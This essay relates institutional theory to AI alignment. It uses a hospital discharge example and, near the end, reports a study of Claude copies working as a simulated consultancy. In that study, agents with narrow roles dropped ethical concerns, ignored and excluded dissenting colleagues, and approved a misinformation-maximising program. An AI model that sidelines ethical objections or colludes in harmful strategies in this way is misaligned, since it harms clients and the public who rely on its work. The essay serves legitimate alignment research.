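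A collective end need not be good, since a gang can have one. A collective good, in Miller's sense, must meet three conditions. An institution's members produce or maintain it through joint activity. It is available to the whole community, at least in principle. The institution's members *ought* to produce it, because it is desirable and the community's members have a joint moral right to it. "Desirable" here means worth wanting, whether or not anyone wants it. Examples include the security that police provide and the knowledge and education that universities provide.

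The third condition makes this a moral theory. People need protection from violence, and this need gives them a shared responsibility to set up something like a police force. Once the force exists, they have a right to its protection. The powers of particular roles have a similar basis. Surgeons, for example, have a right to transplant hearts because patients need new ones. Searle, by contrast, thinks such rights come from collective acceptance. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts in a country that forbids it, since she does a surgeon's work whether or not anyone accepts her as one.

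So an institution can fail by its own standard. For many years, some South African universities excluded black South Africans and spread the ideology of apartheid. Miller can say that they betrayed the purpose of a university, even if everyone who ran them approved of these practices.

But Miller also admits that there is no agreed account of what a modern university is for. Some people think its goals are economic, some want it to make society more equal, and others want it to pursue knowledge for its own sake. He thinks a good account would combine knowledge for its own sake with wider social benefits. He complains that mass enrolment, markets and bureaucracy have pushed academic aims aside, and that universities now confuse excellence with status in the rankings.

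This is a plausible complaint, but someone who thinks universities should mainly prepare people for work might call some of the same changes progress. On Miller's account, the two sides should argue about which goods the community has a right to. They would have to settle that before they could say whether a university's AI tutor served its purpose.

### What keeps an institution going

Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, distinguish two meanings of an institution's function. An *etiological function* is an effect that explains why something exists and persists. For example, the heart circulates blood, which keeps the animal alive. Hindriks and Guala think institutions persist because they help people cooperate.

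Their example is money. Ann produces meat and wants vegetables, but Bob, who grows vegetables, doesn't want meat. Without money, she has to find something he will accept in exchange. With money, she can pay him, and he can spend it on whatever he likes. Both gain, so both have a reason to keep using money.

A *teleological function* is a value that an institution's norms secure. At Ann and Bob's crossroads, for example, the traffic light secures fairness. A rule that always let Ann go first would prevent crashes just as well, but it would not secure fairness.

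An institution can therefore have a strong etiological function and still be bad. Hindriks and Guala suggest that unequal gender roles might give couples more income and more time for their children than they would have with no shared roles. People might then have reasons to follow these roles even while resenting them, which could explain why the roles last but would not justify them. An AI assistant designed to keep a family running smoothly might send every message from the school to the mother because that is what everyone expects.

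Hindriks and Guala also refuse to define institutions by their values, and they criticise Miller for doing so. Miller claims that couples who marry have at least an implicit collective end of reproducing the nuclear family. But some people marry for the tax benefits, and others marry in their eighties. Hindriks and Guala find it incredible that if two couples went through the same procedure and only one had this end, only that couple would be married.

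They make a similar point about universities. Professors may care only about publications, and a university's president may care more about her pet projects than about knowledge. The university may also do something none of them intends, such as showing employers which students are able and hard-working, or helping well-connected families keep their connections. Likewise, a dictionary might define a church by religious worship, while sociologists might discover that it persists because it holds a community together.

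Miller can reply that collective ends are sometimes implicit or latent, so people can have them without thinking about them. This is reasonable up to a point. A nurse may spend her shift thinking about going home, but if she would be horrified to learn that her hospital was making patients sicker, their health is still one of her ends. But the couple who married for tax reasons might not care that they had done nothing for the nuclear family. An implicit end has to make some difference to what people do or to what would upset them, because otherwise nothing could count as evidence that they lacked it.

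However, Hindriks and Guala's approach creates a problem for engineers. They say that anarchists and totalitarians could both use it, because it doesn't assume that any particular values are correct. Someone who wants to reform an institution takes what they call the *design stance*. She treats the institution as though it had a purpose she has chosen, such as equality, efficiency or religious devotion, and asks how its parts could serve that purpose better. This flexibility is useful to social scientists, who may not approve of the institutions they study. But an engineer told to align a system with "the hospital's values" still needs to know whose choice of values to use. Hindriks and Guala's approach doesn't settle this, whereas Miller can at least say that some choices are wrong.

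### Whether cooperation explains enough

Larue (2025), in *Against Guala and Hindriks’ Functionalist Theory of Institutions*, doubts that the benefits of cooperation explain why particular institutions exist or persist. Drivers would avoid collisions if they all kept left, all kept right, or all kept right on weekdays and left at weekends. So the need to prevent collisions can't explain why Swedes drive on the right and the British on the left. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) likewise points out that several arrangements would usually have been good enough.

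Larue also thinks that "cooperative benefits" is too broad, because even slavery and inefficient property laws solve some coordination problems. If solving them were enough to keep an institution going, no institution would ever disappear. Hindriks and Guala could say that they only want to explain why societies have property law at all, not why a country has its particular property law. Larue replies that this would make the theory uninteresting.

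The argument about disappearance is a little too quick, because Hindriks and Guala treat institutions as equilibria, and an equilibrium can break down when circumstances change. For example, shops stop taking cheques when cards become cheaper and easier to use, even though cheques once helped people trade. But explaining why cheques disappeared requires finding out what changed and when, so Larue is right to ask for history.

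His most useful objection is that only historical evidence can show how an institution arose. People may once have walked on the left because most of them were right-handed and wanted to be able to use their swords, or they may have held a meeting and chosen a side. Both stories are plausible. Hindriks and Guala admit that origins are often haphazard, so this criticism applies more to their explanation of persistence.

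An institution's benefits come after it exists, so explaining it by those benefits requires a *feedback loop*, in which a thing's effects help keep it going. Natural selection provides one in biology. Incentives might provide one for institutions, since a driver who keeps to the usual side of the road avoids a crash and so has a reason to keep doing it. Larue does not reject functional explanations in general, and he accepts that incentives could work this way, but he wants evidence that they do. He notes Searle's point that people often pay taxes or keep promises even when they have nothing to gain.

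A hospital's survival therefore doesn't show that healing people keeps it open. It might survive because it is the largest employer in town. To show that healing is the reason, someone would need to find a feedback loop, for example by showing that patients and funders abandon hospitals with poor results.

A hospital might also have no single purpose. According to *Institutions, functions, purposes*, the purposes behind an institution's design mostly belong to participants at different levels, and nobody designs the whole. Owners adopted double-entry bookkeeping, for example, to make sure the people handling their money were honest. In a hospital, an insurer may have written the payment rules and the nurses set the visiting hours, each for their own reasons.

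### Intended, embodied and realised values

If purposes mostly belong to particular rules, it makes sense to examine the rules one at a time. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, has developed an account that covers rules, machines and the AI systems that combine them. He distinguishes three kinds of value:

- *Intended values* are the values that designers aim at.
- *Embodied values* are values that the designers intended and that proper use of the design brings about.
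- *Realised values* are the values that actual use brings about.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does prevent them. Even if its designers cared about the patient's well-being, a badly designed pacemaker does not embody it. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill.

Van de Poel concentrates on embodied values because intentions and results can both mislead anyone judging the design itself. A product made with good intentions can still be useless. Results can depend on bad luck or misuse, so one fatal accident doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

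He treats institutions as rules and applies nearly the same definition to them. An institution *R* embodies a value *V* if "R is conducive to V because R has been designed for V". *R* is conducive to *V* if people achieve or respect *V* when everyone concerned follows *R* in appropriate conditions. The Dutch rule that drivers must keep right embodies safety because lawmakers designed it for safety and it makes the roads safer when drivers follow it. If drivers ignored the rule, it would still embody safety but would not realise it. A rule that promotes a value by accident does not embody that value, although people can later redesign the rule with the value in mind.

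The word "designed" is the weak point. Van de Poel also counts informal customs as institutions, such as greeting one's neighbours, which he thinks people usually create, explicitly or implicitly, to serve politeness. But if implicit design is enough, almost any custom that people find useful could count as designed for whatever makes it useful, and the requirement of intention would exclude very little.

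In this account, an AI system has five building blocks. The last column gives examples for a hospital that uses software to recommend when patients should go home.

| Building block | What it is | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | Physical objects that people design for a function | Beds and heart monitors |
| Human agents | People who use, operate or design parts of the system | Patients, doctors and programmers |
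| Institutions | Rules for people | The discharge policy and the payment rule |
| Artificial agents | Autonomous, interactive and adaptive programs or robots | The discharge planner |
| Technical norms | Rules in code that regulate artificial agents | A block on discharging anyone with a fever |

People follow institutions because they understand them and share expectations about how to behave, whereas a program follows a technical norm because of how its code runs. A new discharge policy therefore affects the planner only if someone translates it into code.

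Unlike a dike or a knife, an artificial agent can also adapt. A planner might embody patient safety when the hospital installs it, then learn from experience in a way that makes it less safe. Van de Poel says such a system *disembodies* the value. He wants people to keep checking which values a system realises and to redesign it when necessary.

People rarely design such a system as a whole. Van de Poel therefore allows a system to embody a value if the components that people designed for that value make the system conducive to it, even if the other components do not embody it. He suggests that it may sometimes be better to build values into technical norms than into the artificial agents themselves.

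This account has trouble with harm that nobody intended. If a recommendation system keeps trapping people in echo chambers, but its designers never aimed at this, van de Poel cannot say that the system embodies untruth or disrespect. He says instead that designers who know about a recurring harm acquire a duty to prevent it, and that if they leave the system unchanged, it fails to embody the opposite, positive values. A list of embodied values would leave such harms out, so people who want to find them should start with realised values.

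### Whether values in a design are a figure of speech

The philosopher Joseph Pitt doubts that it means much to say an object contains values. One of his targets is Winner's claim that Robert Moses built racism into his low bridges. Pitt imagines a blueprint of a bridge and asks someone to point to the value. The drawing shows the bridge's height and the roadbed's depth, and he sees no principled reason to treat one number as a human value and not the other.

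Boaz Miller (not the Miller who proposed the theory of collective goods) tries to answer him in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* with a test he calls the Values-Principle. Under this test, an object embodies a function's values if the function is value-laden, the object needs certain physical features to perform it effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Historians dispute Winner's story about Moses, and Boaz Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument.

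Another of his examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The third part of the test is the hardest to apply here, because a council could say the bars help older people stand up. Someone would then have to ask whether lower bars would help them just as well. This is an ordinary argument about evidence, so Pitt is wrong to suggest there is nothing to find.

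Boaz Miller discusses design documents, odd features and consequences as evidence of values. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. An odd feature, such as the bars on the bench, can lead people to ask what it is for. An HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's, which may show whose needs its makers had in mind. All of this evidence is fallible, because documents can be misleading and consequences can be accidental.

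He limits his argument to material objects and explicitly excludes larger systems such as a state bureaucracy. Applying his test to institutions therefore extends it, with rules taking the place of physical features. His argument that values in technology matter because objects last so long is less convincing for institutions. Moses's bridges would still keep out buses after attitudes to race had changed, but a legislature can rewrite a payment rule without rebuilding anything.

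The difference is smaller once an organisation has written the rule into its software. Organisations hesitate to replace old computer systems, partly because nobody fully understands them any more. Boaz Miller notes that computers from the 1970s still controlled the US nuclear arsenal in 2016. A hospital could keep using a payment rule for years because it was built into the billing system.

### When to send a patient home

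A hypothetical hospital shows how these ideas work together. It has 100 patients with the same illness, receives 10,000 for each admission, and spends 1,500 per patient per day. It can discharge everyone on day 3, in which case 12 patients will have to come back, or on day 5, in which case 6 will. Each readmission brings another fee and lasts as long as the first stay, and nobody comes back twice.

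| | Discharge on day 3 | Discharge on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, including readmissions | 112 | 106 |
| Fees | 1,120,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Bed-days | 336 | 530 |
| Cost of beds | 504,000 | 795,000 |
| Surplus | 616,000 | 265,000 |

Under the payment rule, the hospital earns 351,000 more if it discharges these patients on day 3. Discharge on day 5 is better for their health because six fewer of them have to return, assuming the longer stay does them no other harm.

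Suppose the government chose a fixed fee to stop hospitals from keeping people in bed for no medical reason. The fee discourages long stays, so in van de Poel's terms it embodies efficiency. Its realised effects also include six extra readmissions, which nobody intended.

If the government stopped paying for readmissions, day 3 would still earn more than day 5, with a surplus of 496,000 compared with 205,000. If it kept the fees and added a fine for each readmission, the fine would have to exceed 351,000 / 6 = 58,500 before day 5 earned more. It could instead pay 2,000 for each day in bed. Day 5 would then earn 265,000 and day 3 only 168,000, but the hospital would have a reason to keep people in for longer still.

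The Values-Principle doesn't settle what the original rule embodies. Without a second fee for a patient who went home too soon, hospitals might avoid frail patients who are likely to return. That gives the fee another reasonable justification, even though it seems to put money before health. The principle gives only a sufficient condition, so a rule that doesn't meet it might still embody the value.

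Discharge on day 3 frees 194 bed-days. With 12% of patients returning, each new patient would need an average of 3 × 1.12 = 3.36 bed-days, so the hospital could treat 57 more people, about seven of whom would come back. If there is a long waiting list, early discharge might therefore do more for health overall; otherwise the beds will stand empty and the main gain will be financial.

An AI discharge planner told to promote health could therefore recommend either day. Seumas Miller's theory gives some support to day 3 when others are waiting for a bed, since on his account a collective good is for the whole community. But the patients already in bed also have a right to proper care. Hindriks and Guala would let a reformer judge the hospital by either aim. For van de Poel, the designers would have to choose an aim before the planner could embody it.

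Suppose better predictions let the planner identify the six patients who would return after a three-day stay but not after a five-day one. It could keep just those six until day 5 and send everyone else home on day 3. Only six others would then come back, and the hospital would use 330 bed-days, fewer than under either of the other plans. The patients and the people waiting would no longer have conflicting interests. But the surplus would be 565,000, so the hospital would still earn 51,000 more by sending everyone home on day 3. Real predictions would also be imperfect, and someone would have to decide how much risk of readmission to accept to free a bed.

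### Evidence that would decide between readings of a purpose

This hospital's purpose could be read in at least three ways: to care for the patients it has admitted, to care for everyone who needs treatment, or to earn a surplus. Its mission statement would be weak evidence, because managers could write "health" on the website in all three cases. Better evidence would come from situations in which the three purposes lead to different decisions.

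The table shows which day each reading favours, assuming that the hospital must choose one day for everyone and that treating 57 more people does more good than the early discharges do harm.

| Situation | Admitted patients | Everyone who needs treatment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per admission, long waiting list | Day 5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Fee per admission, no waiting list | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
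| 2,000 per day, no waiting list | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 5 |

If the hospital began discharging patients on day 5 instead of day 3 when the waiting list disappeared, that would suggest it had been trying to serve everyone who needed treatment. If it kept discharging them on day 3 while beds stood empty, it would seem to be run to make a surplus, although the doctors might sincerely think that day 3 was safe. It would be hard to believe they thought so if they moved to day 5 as soon as the payment rule changed, without new medical evidence.

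Records of the rules' design would help too, especially if they show which alternatives the designers rejected and why. The finance office's papers might support a different reading from the ward's, and both readings could be accurate, since different people may have written the rules for different purposes.

The reasons managers give in public are also worth studying. They might tell a patient who complains about being sent home early that someone sicker needed the bed, but never that the hospital needed the money. Even if they are lying, the lie shows which reasons they expect the public to accept.

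Researchers would have to compare many hospitals like this over time to find out what keeps them open. If hospitals with more readmissions lost patients and funding until they closed, while those with fewer survived, this would be evidence of the feedback loop Larue asks for. If survival depended on the surplus and not on readmissions, the claim that healing keeps hospitals open would be much less plausible.

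If a hospital were run for its surplus, that alone would not give it a good reason to use a planner that maximised the surplus. What the hospital *ought* to be for depends partly on moral argument about who has a right to its beds and partly on facts. There is a strong case on health grounds for freeing the beds if many of the 57 people waiting would become seriously ill without prompt treatment, but very little reason to send anyone home early if all 57 could safely wait another month.

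## Whether alignment can be said of a social structure

Calling a hospital misaligned assumes that a hospital can be aligned. The people in a hospital have goals, but it is less obvious that the hospital itself does. The same doubt applies to every proposal to align companies, markets or governments along with AI, because the concept of alignment comes from cases in which one person gives a task to one machine.

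Those cases have four features. They include something with goals, such as a robot trained to deliver boxes, and a principal whose wishes settle what the robot should do. The principal can observe the robot, at least well enough to notice a broken vase. And somebody can correct the robot by retraining it or switching it off.

| | Delivery robot | Company | Housing market | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
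| What has the goals | The robot | Arguably the company, through its board and rules | Only the buyers, sellers and tenants | Only the speakers |
| Principal | Its owner | Its shareholders, though staff, customers and the public also have claims | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| How people observe it | Logs and tests | Accounts, audits and inspections | Prices, rents and sales | Speech and texts |
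| How people correct it | Retraining or switching off | New managers, new rules, fines | Taxes, planning law, rent control | Schooling and spelling reform, with limited effect |

A company has something like all four features: goals, a principal, behavior that people can observe, and rules that people can change. A housing market has no goals or principal, but people can observe it easily and governments often change its rules. Someone can therefore think that a housing market works badly, and try to fix it, without believing that it has goals, just as a mechanic can align a car's wheels without believing that they have any.

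"Aligned" has a narrow sense, pursuing the right goals, and a broad sense, working as some standard requires. The broad sense is unobjectionable, but much of alignment theory applies only to the narrow one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument about incomplete contracts, for example, requires that someone has delegated a task to an agent. A government could write better contracts for the builders it hires, but nobody can write a better contract for the housing market.

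### Companies as agents

The philosopher Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, thinks that some groups have goals in the narrow sense. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. A supermarket chain might meet them too, if its records show a shop is short of milk, its policy is to keep the shelves full, and its buyers place an order.

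The analogy alone would not convince someone who thinks that "the company wants milk" is just shorthand for a claim about its buyers. List therefore also argues that if nobody can make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as rational decision-makers, and scholars of international relations explained the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union in the same way.

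This argument leaves many groups out. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Striking workers do not form an agent either, and neither do villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even though both groups act together. But members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about what it should do, as long as treating the group as an agent is still the best way to explain its behaviour.

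Korinek and Balwit use a less demanding definition of an agent, which covers anything that it is *useful* to describe as pursuing goals. Their examples include a business that seeks profit, a university that advances research and education, and a government that protects its citizens. The same thing can be an agent for one purpose and not for another. For example, it is useful to describe a robot as having goals while it is running, but not while someone is melting it down for scrap.

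The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations fit a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, and that people need ways to make them behave as responsible members of society. List goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics.

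Other philosophers object that only people really have intentions. Fourie (2026) summarises this dispute in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of many individuals into a decision of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members, who have beliefs and intentions because they have conscious minds. In his view, people only talk about a company *as if* it had beliefs and intentions. Spiegel (2026) continues the argument in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, which contrasts List and Pettit's theory with one based on Michael Tomasello's research into how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

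Velasquez's objection matters a great deal for blame but much less for alignment. An AI system may have no conscious mind either, and researchers still ask whether its goals are the right ones. Anyone who accepts as-if goals in a chatbot therefore needs a reason other than the lack of a conscious mind to reject them in a company.

Treating the company as an agent can also help people correct it. List describes Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, for example by taking its assets or limiting its permission to operate, might have filled this gap. Fourie would add that a company can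 own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits whether or not it is a moral agent, so courts don't have to settle that question first.

The usefulness test does not count every social structure as having a goal. If a city caps rents, landlords and tenants may start agreeing on illegal side payments. Each landlord wanted more money and each tenant wanted a flat, which fully explains the payments, so attributing a goal to the market as a whole adds no further prediction. A company is different if it keeps finding new ways to protect its profits after the managers who thought of the old ones have left.

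The case for applying the concept of alignment to social bodies as well as AI is strongest for *organisations*. A particular hospital, university or court may be an agent. Medicine, the market and the law are institutions in which such agents work, and neither List's argument nor the usefulness test shows that these institutions have goals of their own.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Even if a committee or company has goals, it can be hard to find out what they are by asking its members. Suppose a three-member hospital committee is deciding whether to buy an AI tool. All three agree that they should approve it only if it is both safe and useful.

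| | Safe? | Useful? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Ada, Ben and Cleo are each consistent, but the majority views are not. Majorities believe that the tool is safe, that it is useful, and that the committee should reject it, although everyone accepts that a safe and useful tool deserves approval. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

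The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on safety and usefulness and letting the results determine its decision. It would then approve the tool, although two of its three members oppose approval. If it instead voted only on approval, it would reject the tool, but it could not give a reason that most members accept, since most think the tool is safe and most think it is useful.

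The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the procedure. A researcher who surveyed the members on every question could not predict what the committee would do without also reading its rules.

A committee that votes on each condition separately can even approve a tool that every member would reject. Suppose the tool must also be affordable, and only Ada thinks it is too expensive. All three conditions now have a 2–1 majority, so the committee approves the tool. But Ada would reject it as too expensive, Ben as useless and Cleo as dangerous.

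List describes the general result behind such cases. To be rational, a group usually has to let its view on one question depend on its members' views about others, so it can't settle each question separately by a fixed rule such as majority voting. This also helps to explain why organisation matters for agency. A crowd that took a majority vote on every question would soon contradict itself, and nobody could usefully describe it as pursuing goals. A committee with a sensible procedure avoids this, though it sometimes differs from its members.

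In the example, the members share a standard but disagree about whether the tool meets it. The same result can occur when members disagree about values. Suppose a university's three trustees agree that it should open a business institute only if a university ought both to pursue knowledge for its own sake and to serve local employers. If one trustee accepts both purposes, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, a majority will endorse each purpose but a majority will oppose the institute.

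This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an AI system to follow an organisation's values. If a developer trains the hospital's purchasing assistant to agree with most members on each question, the assistant will learn the contradiction. The developer could copy the committee's procedure instead, but the assistant would then make the same decisions, including any that the members think are bad.

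In List's account, what a group thinks still depends on what its members think, because the procedure works only on their views. The dilemma therefore doesn't show that the committee has a mind independent of its members. If Ben changed his mind about usefulness, the committee that votes on approval would change its decision. Asking the members is thus necessary but not enough.

### Staff with values of their own

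LaCroix points to a difference between human and artificial agents that makes the comparison harder. An employer and a worker each have their own values, so conflict is possible from the start. An AI system, he argues, has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it, however imperfectly.

LaCroix is comparing individual agents, and he treats AI alignment as one case of a wider class of coordination problems, so he does not object to the comparison in general. But his contrast raises the question of which kind of agent an institution resembles. A hospital's founding statute, discharge policy and payment rules are something like a program. The hospital also has nurses, surgeons and managers with their own consciences, career interests and financial obligations. A legislature can rewrite the statute quickly, but doing so will not change what the staff want.

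Korinek and Balwit make the difference between giving people incentives and programming machines look smaller. They see incentives as a workaround that a principal uses when it can't change how an agent is built, and programmers also need workarounds when they have to build on clunky old software. People also sometimes "reprogram" one another. Parents teach children what to care about, managers and military leaders try to inspire their staff, and religion and morality have long changed what people want.

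LaCroix's contrast is also weaker on the AI side than it appears. The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin had learned that goal in training. Developers influence the goals such systems learn, but they don't write those goals into the code.

Institutions still differ from technology in most of the ways that come from being made of people. A company may retrain a model until it stops objecting, but a hospital that tried to do the same to its nurses would wrong them. Correcting an institution therefore has moral limits that correcting software may not have. The nurses' own values can also protect patients. If the hospital starts sending patients home too early, a nurse can refuse to go along with it, whereas a perfectly obedient workforce would comply.

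Social institutions and AI systems also differ in whether the principal is part of the agent. List notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. The owner of a robot can switch it off from outside, but citizens who want to correct their government are part of the state, and some of them work for it.

### What counts as a good reason

So far the argument has started with individuals and asked what happens when they combine. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) object to this starting point. They criticize Stańczak and colleagues for reducing the relation between AI and institutions to a deal between a principal and an agent, and Leibo and colleagues for explaining social norms through individuals' approval and disapproval. Such models can show how to combine people's values,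 but they leave out how institutions formed those values.

Their alternative, the *institutional logic*, comes from organisation studies. It is the pattern of reasoning and legitimacy typical of one social order. The seven orders are family, community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation. Sarkar and Faik reproduce a chart of idealised types that covers six of them.

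| Order | What makes a decision legitimate | What people try to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Unconditional loyalty | Family honour |
| Religion | Sacredness | The religious meaning of natural events |
| State | Democratic participation | The good of the community |
| Market | Share price | Profit |
| Profession | Personal expertise | Personal reputation |
| Corporation | The firm's market position | The size of the firm |

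Suppose a hospital is considering closing a small maternity ward. An investor might ask whether the ward makes money, a surgeon whether the staff deliver enough babies to stay skilled, and a local politician whether residents had a say. Each question is reasonable in one order but can seem irrelevant in another. People who move between these orders change what they treat as a good reason, sometimes within a single meeting.

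Sarkar and Faik use this theory to study how organisations make decisions about AI alignment, such as whose ratings to train on. They want "structural transparency", which would show the institutional pressures behind a system as well as its data and code. Their example is a hypothetical university that signs a long contract for an AI tutoring system. The vendor controls the training data, the safety principles and the tests, while the university can adjust little more than the system's instructions and who has access. Official statements describe the tutor as a complement to human teaching, but internal planning documents mention savings on graduate students' labour.

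The method has five steps:

1. *Identify the logics behind the decisions.* An analyst can compare the organisation's practices with the idealised types, count telling words in its documents, or interview people. In the university's case, Sarkar and Faik find professional and market logics.
2. *Work out how the logics relate.* In a *hybrid*, both really guide decisions. In a *hijacked* logic, the organisation uses the language of one logic while following another. The analyst asks whether the secondary logic lasts, whether it affects core practices, and whether there is a credible way to settle conflicts.
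3. *Look for effects on the wider field.* Market reasoning already has some influence in higher education, and the tutor could strengthen it, even in research. Safeguards such as tenure and faculty control of the curriculum would limit this.
4. *Look for pressure from outside.* The graduate students object to the use of their past tutoring records and to losing work. Interviews could show whether the university changes anything in response.
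5. *Trace the likely harms.* Academics on the oversight committee may protect teaching standards, but nothing protects the graduate students' jobs or their claim to the data.

The distinction between hybrid and hijacked logics is the most useful part of Sarkar and Faik's method and the hardest to apply. They call the university's arrangement a hybrid, partly because the contract is long and partly because market reasoning drove the decision to buy the tutor. A long contract shows that the business relationship will last, but it is weak evidence that professional standards will. When an organisation calls a tutor a complement in public and a saving in private, that looks rather like a hijacked logic. If Sarkar and Faik can reach a doubtful answer in their own example, other analysts will probably disagree about real cases, where the documents are messier. They say that the method still needs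 a real case study.

The objection to individualism is best understood as a warning about circular reasoning. Academics who have spent twenty years under pressure from university rankings may sincerely want a tutor that improves the rankings. If alignment means matching what the staff want, the tutor is aligned, but the institution has helped shape the standard by which people judge it. Surveying more academics would not solve this problem.

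However, the objection doesn't show that an institutional logic has goals. Nobody can give the market order an instruction or take it to court. In Sarkar and Faik's example, the university and the vendor decide, and the logics supply the reasons they find acceptable. This fits List's view, since he also denies that anyone can work out a group's attitude on a question just from its members' attitudes on that question. The two approaches also complement each other, because List explains how a committee's decision can differ from its members' opinions, and Sarkar and Faik ask where those opinions came from.

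### The same model, alone and in an organisation

Törnberg's case for experiments on AI agents also applies to organisations, since researchers can run the same model alone or in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using several models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

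They used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy had to advise a client, for example on how a regional bank could increase its profits. The researchers based these scenarios on conduct that US federal agencies had accused real companies of, such as discriminatory lending. Copies of the same model played the consultancy's managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. For comparison, a single copy received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their deliberations before writing its own proposal.

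Another model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. "Misaligned" here means departing from the developer's published standard, and Shen and colleagues don't claim to measure ethics more broadly.

In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles and get as many views as possible, but false articles tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored the programs by counting false articles and missed cases, so these results didn't depend on a grader's judgement.

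On average across the tasks, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 1 to 7, Opus 4.1's ethics score was 2.92 points higher when it worked alone, partly because single agents more often refused to write a harmful proposal, which earned a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a plan for social media growth, for instance, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the organisation 3.41.

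Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI grader had given 0.42 and 0.85. Although the human and AI scores for individual proposals agreed only moderately, both were lower on average for the organisations.

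The records of the runs suggest two causes. When managers divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, stopped thinking about ethics, whereas the single agent worked on the whole problem. Agents who did raise concerns also had little effect, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped copying them on later messages. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself.

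The researchers then repeated the tests with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the organisations' ethics scores fell below the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap almost vanished in two settings but stayed the same in the news task, where single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed differences in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini was worse at business in an organisation, partly because it couldn't format the emails correctly. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model that behaves well alone does not do so in an organisation.

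This is good evidence that alignment can be a property of how agents are organised. Every agent was a copy of the same model, so any difference between the organisation and the single agent must come from the roles, the instructions and the way the agents passed messages. Evaluating only the individual model would have missed the problem.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about human institutions. Shen and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on human organisations, where barriers to information and badly chosen local incentives also cause trouble, but they didn't test any people. A human analyst whose colleagues stop answering her emails might call a regulator or a journalist, or she might keep quiet because she has rent to pay, which none of the simulated agents had to worry about. It isn't clear whether these differences would make a human consultancy better or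 worse than the simulated one.

The experiment also did not show which structure would be safer. The researchers tried 90 organisations of different shapes and sizes, but shape and size made only a small difference. It mattered more whether the agents' instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics. A reformer could conclude that dividing work among specialists is risky, but not that a flat hospital would treat its patients better than a hierarchical one.

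### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on Shen and colleagues' study and a few others to argue more broadly that alignment does not generally *compose*, meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. If a group of aligned models needs a separate check, then aligning the models has not made the group safe. Aligning the group won't be enough either, because the group will interact with people, institutions and changing incentives. In Großmann's view, people have to establish alignment again at each level.

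He admits that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned to begin with. In one, an agent counted as aligned if it kept its default opinion, and pressure to conform pushed whole populations towards the opposite opinion. In another, the order in which agents spoke changed the group's decision. A defender of individual alignment could reply that better agents would have resisted the pressure.

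This reply doesn't work for the committee that approves an expensive, useless and dangerous tool. Each member correctly applies the agreed standard to the facts as they see them, yet the group does what all of them oppose. One such case is enough to show that a group of aligned members need not itself be aligned.

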